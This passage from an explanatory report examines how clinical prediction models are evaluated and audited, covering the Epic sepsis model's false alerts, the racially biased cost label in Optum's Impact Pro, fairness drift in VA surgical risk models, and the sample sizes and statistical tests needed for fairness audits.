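The thresholds vary so much that a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's. At Michigan, MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would catch far fewer than 60% of cases.

#### Why only 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis

Positive predictive value follows from sensitivity, specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly leaves alone) and prevalence (the share of patients who have sepsis):

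PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan, the model's sensitivity was 60% and its specificity was 83%, and the prevalence of sepsis was 4.1%. The share of flagged patients who have sepsis is therefore 0.0246 / (0.0246 + 0.1630), or 13%. In 1,000 encounters, the model would flag about 25 of the 41 patients with sepsis and 163 of the 959 without it. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 23 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the alerts. For half the flagged patients to have sepsis, specificity would have to rise to about 97.4% with sensitivity unchanged.

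Michigan's sepsis rate was 5.9% overall but 4.1% in the researchers' analysis, which excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may well have recognised many of these cases without help, but the model gave no reliable early warning of them.

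### One score per patient or one per prediction

The same model looks good when researchers count one result per patient and much weaker when they judge every score. Suppose a patient develops sepsis after 100 hours in hospital. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, so by then it has produced 400, including 16 in the last four hours. Suppose 40 of the earlier scores and four of the last 16 are above the threshold. Researchers who count one result per patient would record a success, even if the first alert came three days too early to be useful. Researchers who judge every score with a four-hour horizon would record four correct warnings, 40 false ones and 12 misses, which gives a positive predictive value of 9% and a sensitivity of 25%.

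A model scored on each prediction has to identify when a patient is about to develop sepsis, as well as who is at risk. This is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. But the 24 to 69 evaluations in the table overstate the work, because they count successive high scores for one patient as separate alerts, and few nurses would examine the same patient every 15 minutes. Measured over the whole stay, the figure falls to four to eight evaluations, which may be good enough for a list of patients to watch.

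*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts health system near Boston. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one when evaluated per patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one when evaluated per prediction with an eight-hour horizon. Tufts used Epic's general version without local retraining. The study also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay before averaging, so the model got no credit for telling new arrivals from patients who had been there for days. Both choices may help explain why 0.62 is so far below the per-prediction figures from the other four health systems.

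Tuttle and colleagues argue that measuring performance per patient tends to make a model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest from the whole stay. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than about five hours. If scores were pure noise and each had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, they would still seem to predict sepsis, because a patient with eight hours of scores would cross it 27% of the time and a patient with 4.7 hours only 17% of the time.

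The bias can also go the other way. Among the admitted patients Kamran and colleagues studied, those without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours. Patients without sepsis therefore probably had far more scores to take a maximum from, which may be why version 1 came out slightly below 0.5.

### Alerts that change the outcome data

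No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers infer it from records. Under the consensus definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. The model's alerts are meant to prompt those same orders, so the model can change the ground-truth labels that researchers later use to check it.

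Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 130 have sepsis. Some of the other 870 have failing organs for another reason, such as heart disease. If the alerts lead doctors to take cultures and give antibiotics to 40 of these patients with failing organs as a precaution, the records will show 170 sepsis cases, and the positive predictive value will rise from 13% to 17% although the model is no better. If early antibiotics instead prevent organ failure in 20 of the 130 patients with sepsis, those 20 will never meet the criteria, so their useful alerts will look false and the positive predictive value will fall from 13% to 11%.

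A third group, patients whose sepsis neither the model nor a doctor suspects, can be missing from the evaluation's sepsis cases. These patients may get no culture or antibiotics, and the evaluation then counts them as not having sepsis. Leaving them out makes the measured sensitivity too high. Lenders have a similar problem, because they never learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

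Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy of version 2. It is somewhat reassuring that they found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, but all four health systems had previously used version 1 alerts, so this comparison would miss any distortion common to both versions. The Tufts data are a better check because version 2 ran there in silent mode, with its scores hidden from clinical teams. Its AUROC per patient at Tufts was 0.86, within the range of the other four systems, so its own alerts probably do not explain most of its improvement. For version 1, the 2021 validation excluded hospitalisations in which alerts could have appeared, and its AUROC of 0.63 almost matches the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues found without that exclusion.

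Running a model silently is the cleanest way to collect such data, but it deprives patients of any benefit from the alerts. The four health systems depended on the alerts for care, so they did not run both versions silently. A hospital introducing its first sepsis model can run it silently more easily because no one relies on it yet.

### Alert fatigue and the pandemic

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Although the number of patients fell by 35%, total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

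Much of the increase in the share of patients with alerts could have happened without the model becoming less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which sent many of the healthier patients home. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 alerts a day would have covered 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day added to the workload, but the researchers did not test how many were correct. COVID-19 patients were often severely ill, so an alert could correctly identify a patient in danger but still prompt a routine designed for bacterial infections.

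Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Staff noticed the change in alert volume within weeks, but researchers did not publish the model's poor accuracy in ordinary times until 2021. Pausing alerts also stops the correct ones, so a hospital needs another way to find the patients they would have flagged.

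There is less direct evidence of alert fatigue than the number of false alarms suggests. The validations count false alerts but do not measure how often those alerts led staff to ignore a correct one. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests a positive predictive value of about 60% is a reasonable balance, while version 2 achieved 13% to 26% per encounter. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

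Hospitals often mute further alerts for several hours after a patient's first. In the four-system study, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. At Tufts, muting cut the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nearly 14% of scores in the first two hours of a stay were high enough for an alert, compared with 2% to 3% later. An early false alarm could therefore block the model's alerts for the next eight hours, when many of the sepsis cases began. The drop in AUROC may overstate the harm to care on the ward, because a nurse who has seen the first alert may watch the patient more closely.

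### How many hospitals check their models

In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 of the model, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1, so the correction that began in 2022 was far from complete. A hospital that has not measured either version on its own patients has little reason to switch quickly.

Surveys suggest that such checks are common but not universal. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals with such models evaluated and monitored them after deployment. This seems to be the share that did so for most or all of their models, since about 79% did so for at least some. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks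 or the course of their health.

The monitoring figures come from the hospitals' own answers, and "monitoring" could mean anything from counting alerts to comparing every score with the patient's outcome. Counting alerts would have revealed the surge in alerts in 2020, and drift tests on patient data might have too. But neither method would have revealed that a model with a steady number of alerts had an AUROC of 0.63 from the start.

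In 2024, 70.7% of hospitals evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, but only 56.9% did so for bias. At Tufts, where researchers compared age groups, version 2 of the Epic model flagged 32% of patients over 69 without sepsis, but fewer than 1% of those under 34. It also caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and only 35% in the younger one, although the younger group had just 54 cases.

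## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of need

The developer of a widely used American health-care model trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, but hospitals used it to find patients who needed extra help. The Epic sepsis model did badly once researchers compared its scores with what happened to patients, but this model passed such checks for years because they compared its scores only with cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

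The extra help was a place in a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and better-coordinated treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on software to choose candidates. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would benefit them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper does not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

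### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers obtained records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For each patient and year, they had the score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, the patient's actual costs, and a health record with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. They took Black and white patients with equal scores and compared their health during the year the score was supposed to predict.

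At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. An illness is counted only if someone has diagnosed it, so the team also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Judging by earlier clinical studies, the gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

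The software predicted a patient's total medical spending for the next year from one year of data on age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Spending was a biased proxy label for need, because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudice. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

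### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients are equally ill, but each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending a year in group A and $2,250 in group B, perhaps because people in group B live further from specialists. A model predicts next year's spending perfectly from past bills, without knowing who belongs to which group. A care programme gives its 150 places to the patients with the highest predictions.

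| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Spending per patient in A | Spending per patient in B | Who gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | $15,000 | $11,250 | Everyone |
| 4 | 50 | $12,000 | $9,000 | Group A only |
| 3 | 100 | $9,000 | $6,750 | Nobody |
| 0 to 2 | 800 | $6,000 or less | $4,500 or less | Nobody |

None of the 50 group B patients with four conditions are selected, while all 50 equally ill patients in group A are. Patients with a predicted cost of $9,000 have three conditions in group A and four in group B.

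Every check against spending gives a perfect result. The average error is zero. The model is also calibrated in both groups, which means that patients with a given prediction go on to have that cost on average. If a "real case" is one of the 150 most expensive patients, the AUROC is 1, sensitivity is 100% in both groups and the fairness gap is zero. Drift alarms stay silent, because group B's lower spending is in last year's data as well as this year's. (Some fairness gaps do appear only after deployment, but this one was in the training label.)

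If a real case is instead a patient with at least four conditions, sensitivity is still 100% in group A but falls to 50% in group B. The predictions have not changed, so the gap of 50 percentage points comes only from the change in the ground-truth label.

The actual score passed the same kinds of check, and a test for racial bias in its cost predictions would have found almost none. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

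Selection rates would also have been falsely reassuring, because they don't account for how sick patients are. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the software selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. But Black patients had 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

Professional evaluations also used the proxy label, cost. Winkelman and Mehmud (2007), in *A Comparative Analysis of Claims-Based Tools for Health Risk Assessment*, a study for the Society of Actuaries, measured how well commercial models predicted patients' costs over the next 12 months. Impact Pro explained 24.4% of the variation, the second-best result among 11 models tested as sold. The study also compared predicted and actual costs by disease and by level of spending. Ingenix, which owned Impact Pro at the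 time, replied that the accuracy of such models in care management was equally important to research. But when the society evaluated ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it again measured accuracy by cost.

### What the figure of 46.5% describes

According to the paper's summary, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are for patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile, and the second comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient above that cutoff with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally healthy. About 3,000 of the yearly scores in the sample were above the cutoff, so the simulation replaced roughly 860 white patients.

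A better model would not necessarily have this effect. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually had that year, which a model would have to predict. It also never moved a white patient up from below the line, however ill, so it probably ended with a higher share of Black patients than ranking by illness alone would have. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) says that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the rise to 46.5%. Obermeyer's team tested such a replacement separately and found a smaller effect.

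The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data, again without race, and changed only the label each model predicted. The table describes the patients in the remaining third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
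| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The change also weakens the best defence of the cost label, that these programmes exist partly to save money. The programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care. The model trained on chronic illnesses found patients with almost as much avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) as the model trained on total cost, 18.2% compared with 18.7%.

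### Who could have found the bias

Finding the bias required each patient's risk score, race, costs and a measure of illness independent of cost. Developers usually keep commercial algorithms secret, so outside researchers can often show that two groups fare differently but have to guess why. These researchers had the software's inputs and scores and knew which outcome it predicted. They contacted the developer only after finishing the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

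People inside the system had much of the same information. The hospital held the records, and the developer later repeated the analysis on its own national data, so it evidently had patients' race or could obtain it. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients' care at the same level of need. But nobody doing the usual evaluations had a reason to compare the scores with anything except cost.

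The team could not release the patients' records for privacy reasons, so they published their code and a synthetic dataset of made-up records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. Others can use these to test new methods on the case, but reanalyzing synthetic records is not an independent replication.

### How long the score had been in use

It is unknown when the failure began. ThinkAdvisor's *Louisiana Blue to Use Predictive Modeling Software* (2002) reports that an insurer had agreed to use Impact Pro, so a product by that name was on sale 17 years before the study. The version in the study may have been quite different, and its developer may have chosen the cost label later.

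By the end of 2013, the hospital's records contained both risk scores and illnesses for the same patients, so the first signal of the bias came no later than that. The developer confirmed the result before the paper appeared in October 2019, so the detection delay was at least about five years, or about 17 if the product already had the same bias in 2002.

### The developer's response

After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and the training process but replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the developer planned to use an improved label in a future version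 of the product.

The company defended the score publicly. On 25 October 2019, New York's health commissioner and its superintendent of financial services asked UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company told Star Tribune that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was correct but did not answer the criticism. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum also called the researchers' conclusions "misleading", arguing that hospitals should combine the cost model with other data and, above all, with doctors' knowledge of their patients.

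Doctors corrected little of the score's bias, if any. They consider one patient at a time and have no list of equally ill patients with lower scores. About 1,300 of the hospital's roughly 100,000 yearly records were for patients enrolled in the programme, and 19.2% of those patients were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. The difference is about 12 people, and the paper's test suggests that it could easily be due to chance. If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level of the score, 26.9% would have been Black.

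Optum's 2024 product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, still offered the software as a way to forecast spending and the need for medical services. It is unknown whether or when the software was corrected.

### Later research on choosing a label

Independent data support the mechanism. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found that Black people in a national survey averaged about $4,000 a year in medical spending, compared with $5,900 for white people. In 2015–2016, 7.1% of Black people were in the top tenth of spending, compared with 10.7% of white people, and the Black people in that group were considerably sicker than the white people in it. A programme that selected people from the general population by cost would therefore choose Black people less often than white people, although the programme at Obermeyer's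 hospital chose them more often.

Not every cost model shows the same bias. Milliman (2020), a consulting firm that sells risk models, tested two of its own on Medicare patients and found no racial bias under the definition in the *Science* paper. Milliman had an interest in the result, but the result is plausible because both models predict cost from diagnoses. Two patients with the same recorded diagnoses should get similar scores even if much less has been spent on one patient's care.

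*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares simple and complex models trained on future cost, and checks whether they identify patients who will have at least three chronic diseases the following year. When cost is the only label available, leaving out some inputs can make a model fairer and better at finding ill patients. In the invented example, a model given only the number of conditions would predict $13,125 for everyone with five and $10,500 for everyone with four. It would predict spending less accurately than the original model but would rank patients by need.

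The programme itself can distort the cost label further. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalyses the data that Obermeyer's team released and finds that cost misclassifies need at different rates for enrolled and unenrolled patients. Enrolled patients may cost more simply because they get more care. If those higher costs raise their scores the next year, the software could keep selecting the same people.

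A count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy for need. It treats mild high blood pressure and kidney failure as one illness each, and patients who seldom see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. It also doesn't directly measure who would benefit most from the programme. These limits make the laboratory results important to the original study. Cost, diagnoses and blood tests have different weaknesses, so a developer who compares several such measures is more likely to notice that one of them treats a group differently.

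*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method that partly automates the comparison. AEquity measures how well a model can learn each candidate label for each group, and in this case it needed only 1,024 patients to help choose a fairer label. But people still have to propose the candidate labels and collect data for them. If every candidate were a form of total spending, AEquity could not select a measure of illness.

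### US rules in 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule explicitly applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools". *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, says the term covers tools that assess health or determine eligibility, so it would probably include a score like Impact Pro. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among those struck down, and that section was still in force in June 2026.

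Hospitals and other organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024). The score in the *Science* paper used age and sex, so the duty would have covered it. But the duty depends on a tool's inputs, and the score's bias came from its label. A model that predicted cost from past bills alone would not trigger the duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to its use.

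The rule also does not prescribe particular steps for checking a tool, according to an HHS letter explaining it, and McDermott notes that it does not specify how often hospitals must do so. Many US hospitals say they evaluate their predictive models for bias, but a hospital could truthfully say so after comparing predicted and actual costs by race, the check that Impact Pro would have passed.

For this reason, Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to start by identifying who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, which proxies the system uses and why those proxies represent the real goal. One-off and recurring audits would both miss a biased label if they took the developer's objective for granted.

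Hospitals may soon have less help finding out what a model predicts. Federal certification rules for health software currently require "model cards", which are standard descriptions of AI tools. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposal that the government's health technology office (ASTP/ONC) published on 29 December, would remove that requirement. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The change was still a proposal in August 2026.

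## Surgical risk models checked for fairness over ten years

Impact Pro's bias came from its training label, so it was there from the start. A model can also become less fair after hospitals begin using it, because treatments, patients or record-keeping change more for one group than another. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance that drifts differently across groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for it in ten years of surgeries on US veterans.

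### Three models, with and without updates

The team used records of 1,739,666 operations at Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) facilities from 2013 to 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models follow the design of an American College of Surgeons risk calculator that helps surgeons and patients discuss risks before an operation. Race was not an input. The team ran the models on operations from 2014 to September 2023 and measured their performance for each quarter, separately for Black and white patients and for women and men. They worked with past records, so the predictions did not affect anyone's care.

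The team left the original version of each model unchanged and attached an alarm to a second version. The alarm was an ADWIN detector that fired when predicted risks moved further from actual outcomes across all patients. Software then determined whether to recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to fit recent outcomes. Over the ten years, it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates kept overall calibration stable or restored it, but had mixed effects on the gaps between groups.

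| Gap | Original model | Updated model | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Stayed near its initial size | Narrowed |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Grew less | Partly narrowed |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and white patients | Grew | Grew | No clear change |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Shrank | Stayed about the same | Widened |

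Recalibration gives all patients with the same old score the same new score. If a score of 10% means a 12% risk for women and an 8% risk for men, no single correction is right for both. The correction will fit men better because they had 91% of the operations.

Women had fewer complications, and fewer of the healthy women got false flags, so the accuracy gaps between women and men do not mean that the models served women worse overall. At the start, the readmission model's accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the share of later-readmitted patients it caught was 13.8 points lower for women. As the accuracy gap grew, men got relatively more false flags. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, for whom it had started 1.3 points higher.

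Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not correct for testing many trends, but they used a 1% significance level instead of 5%. With nine measures, three outcomes, two pairs of groups and two versions of each model, there are 108 possible trends in the gaps, and about one would look significant by chance alone. The growing accuracy gap between women and men appeared in all three original models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps grew gradually, so they have no clear date of onset.

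### How an overall alarm can miss one group

Suppose a model predicts an 8% risk of readmission for each of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom are women. The expected total is 800 readmissions, 80 of them among women. Then a change in aftercare raises the women's actual rate to 11%, while the men's stays at 8%. The hospital now has 830 readmissions. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 27, so an alarm on the total would probably not go off. Among women, there are 110 readmissions instead of 80. Chance typically moves that number by only about nine, so the 30 extra readmissions are strong evidence that the women's rate has risen.

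If the men's rate also happened to fall to 7.7%, the total would be back at about 800. An overall alarm would then have no change to detect, even with more data or a tighter threshold.

An alarm can also miss a decline in a metric it doesn't track. In the VA study, the updates restored the readmission model's accuracy and calibration but reduced its sensitivity to below its initial level. The readmission rate had fallen from 9.3% to 7.3%, so recalibration probably lowered most scores, and fewer patients reached the cut-off.

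### How many operations a comparison takes

A hospital that tracks each group separately avoids this dilution, but it needs enough cases in each. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that accounts for groups of different sizes. For a comparison of sensitivity, the number of real cases needed in both groups together is

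cases ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) / s + p₂(1 − p₂) / (1 − s)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities and s is the first group's share of the cases. As before, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. To distinguish 80% from 70% with groups of equal size, an auditor needs 580 cases, or 290 in each group.

If 1% of patients die and the smaller group makes up 10% of patients, it takes about 290,000 operations to observe 290 deaths in that group. The VA system performed about 160,000 eligible operations a year, so it would need nearly two years. This calculation somewhat overstates the number of operations needed, because by then the larger group would have about 2,600 deaths, far more than 290. Those extra deaths make the larger group's estimate more precise, so the smaller group needs only about 179 deaths, which takes 179,000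 operations in total. The table applies the same calculation to all three outcomes.

| Outcome | Share of patients | Operations needed | VA system | Hospital with 10,000 operations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1% | 179,000 | 13 months | 18 years |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 78,000 | 6 months | 8 years |
| Readmission | 8.5% | 21,000 | 7 weeks | 2 years |

No hospital can wait 18 years to learn whether its model misses more deaths in one group. After one year it would have about ten deaths in the smaller group, enough to reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 80% against 36%. Hospitals can pool their records to get an answer sooner, but a gap that exists at only one of them will look smaller in the pooled data.

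The VA recorded fewer than about 36 deaths among women each quarter, so a single quarter's data could reliably reveal only gaps in sensitivity of about 24 points or more. In the 2013 test data, which included fewer than 30 deaths among women, the mortality model's sensitivity was 8.6 points higher for women than for men, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. Accuracy and calibration are calculated from all patients, including the 99% who survived, so drift in these measures is much easier to see than drift in the share of deaths the model misses.

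Combining attributes, for example to study older Black women, makes groups smaller still. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports adequate statistical power for 75% of groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a lender refuses 40% of all applicants and a group has three members, chance alone would lead to three refusals 6.4% of the time, so a test at the 5% level could never give a significant result for that group.

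#### No significant gap does not mean no gap

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a fairness audit on synthetic patients and found a gap of 11 percentage points between age groups, which was not significant for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 real cases, and the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. They recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every result, so that readers can tell whether a non-significant result reflects a fair model or too little data.

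To show that a model is fair, an auditor has to rule out any unacceptably large gap between groups. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) calculated how many patients this takes if the acceptable range for the smaller group's sensitivity is 0.8 to 1.25 times the larger group's. If 1% of patients have the outcome and the smaller group makes up 25% of patients, an audit needs about 30,700 patients, assuming the model is equally sensitive in both groups.

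That margin is very loose. It would barely allow a model that finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in the other, a gap that Watson and colleagues consider probably unacceptable. They suggest that a ratio of 0.95 might be more suitable. By the same approximation, the stricter margin would raise the number of patients needed to about 580,000, or more than three and a half years of VA surgery.

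### When group membership is missing

All these calculations assume the auditor knows each person's group. US lenders often don't, because they generally may not ask for an applicant's race except for mortgages. Data protection law can have a similar effect elsewhere, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Medical records often include ethnicity, but with gaps. In a dataset of 20,413 patients described in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, ethnicity was unknown for 2,237, more than were recorded as Black (1,584) or Asian (508).

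#### Inferring it

US regulators have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to infer race from people's surnames and addresses. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a particular neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the probability of being Black is 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or about 73%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false because relatives may share a surname and live near each other.

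Misclassification mixes the groups, which by itself makes the gaps between them look smaller. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows this for regression analyses. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% for group A and 70% for group B. If 5% of people labelled A really belong to B and 20% of people labelled B really belong to A, the measured sensitivities are 79.5% and 72%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, and the auditor needs almost 80% more cases to detect it.

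The errors can also exaggerate a gap, because they are not random. BISG gives the highest probability of being Black to Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are poorer and lenders refuse more people there, the applicants whom BISG labels as Black will have a higher refusal rate than Black applicants in general. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that the estimate also depends on how high a probability the auditor requires before assigning a label. The estimated gap can therefore be far off even when BISG's overall accuracy in guessing race is high.

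Inferring sensitive attributes also intrudes on privacy, because it labels people who never disclosed them. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) explores ways to estimate rates for groups without labelling each person. This would reduce the intrusion, but the estimates still depend on data linking names, addresses or other traits to group membership.

#### Asking people

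Voluntary questions give better labels, but some people will not answer them. Suppose half of group B responds. The model's sensitivity is 78% for those who respond and 62% for those who don't, perhaps because people who distrust the hospital visit it less and have thinner records. The true sensitivity for group B is 70%, but the audit would report 78%, only two points from group A. Surveying more people would not remove this error.

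Collecting demographic data also creates a sensitive record that someone could leak or misuse. But Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021), in *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, consider this data necessary for finding and correcting bias. A hospital can limit the risk by storing the data separately from patients' treatment records and giving only auditors access to both.

#### Searching for badly served clusters

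Software can instead group similar cases and look for clusters in which the model does badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tried this on 223,228 chest X-rays with a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 90% across the clusters but only from 80% to 94% across the usual groups, which are defined by recorded information, so clustering found problems that did not show up in those groups.

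The search can also find problems that do not exist. If software divides a uniformly 85% accurate model's cases into 100 clusters of 50, the worst cluster will have an accuracy of about 72% by chance, so the auditor has to check suspicious clusters on new data. A cluster may also reflect a type of scanner instead of a kind of patient. Someone has to look at the patients' details to find out which, so the search delays the loss of privacy but does not prevent it.

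### Checking repeatedly without more false alarms

The sample-size formula is for one planned comparison. An auditor who repeats an ordinary test every quarter will sooner or later get a false alarm, as with the drift tests. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sequential test that allows a check after every new case. For sensitivity, it works like a gambler who starts with $1:

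1. Before seeing the next result from each group, the gambler stakes a share of the money on the model catching the real case from group A and missing the one from group B.
2. If that happens, the money grows by that share. If the reverse happens, it shrinks by the same share. If the model catches both or misses both, nothing changes.
3. The alarm fires when the $1 has grown to $20.

If the model is equally sensitive in both groups, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If its sensitivity is 80% in group A and 70% in group B, the best stake is about 26% of the gambler's money, and the gambler reaches $20 after roughly 230 pairs on average. In practice, software has to learn from earlier results which way to bet and how much, which takes longer. If one group makes up 10% of patients, collecting 230 pairs of surgical deaths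 would take about 17 months of VA operations.

The expected wait for an alarm grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a five-point gap takes about four times as long to detect as a ten-point gap. If an auditor wants to ignore gaps of up to five points, a ten-point gap also takes about four times as long to detect as it would with no tolerance, because only the five points above the tolerance count as evidence.

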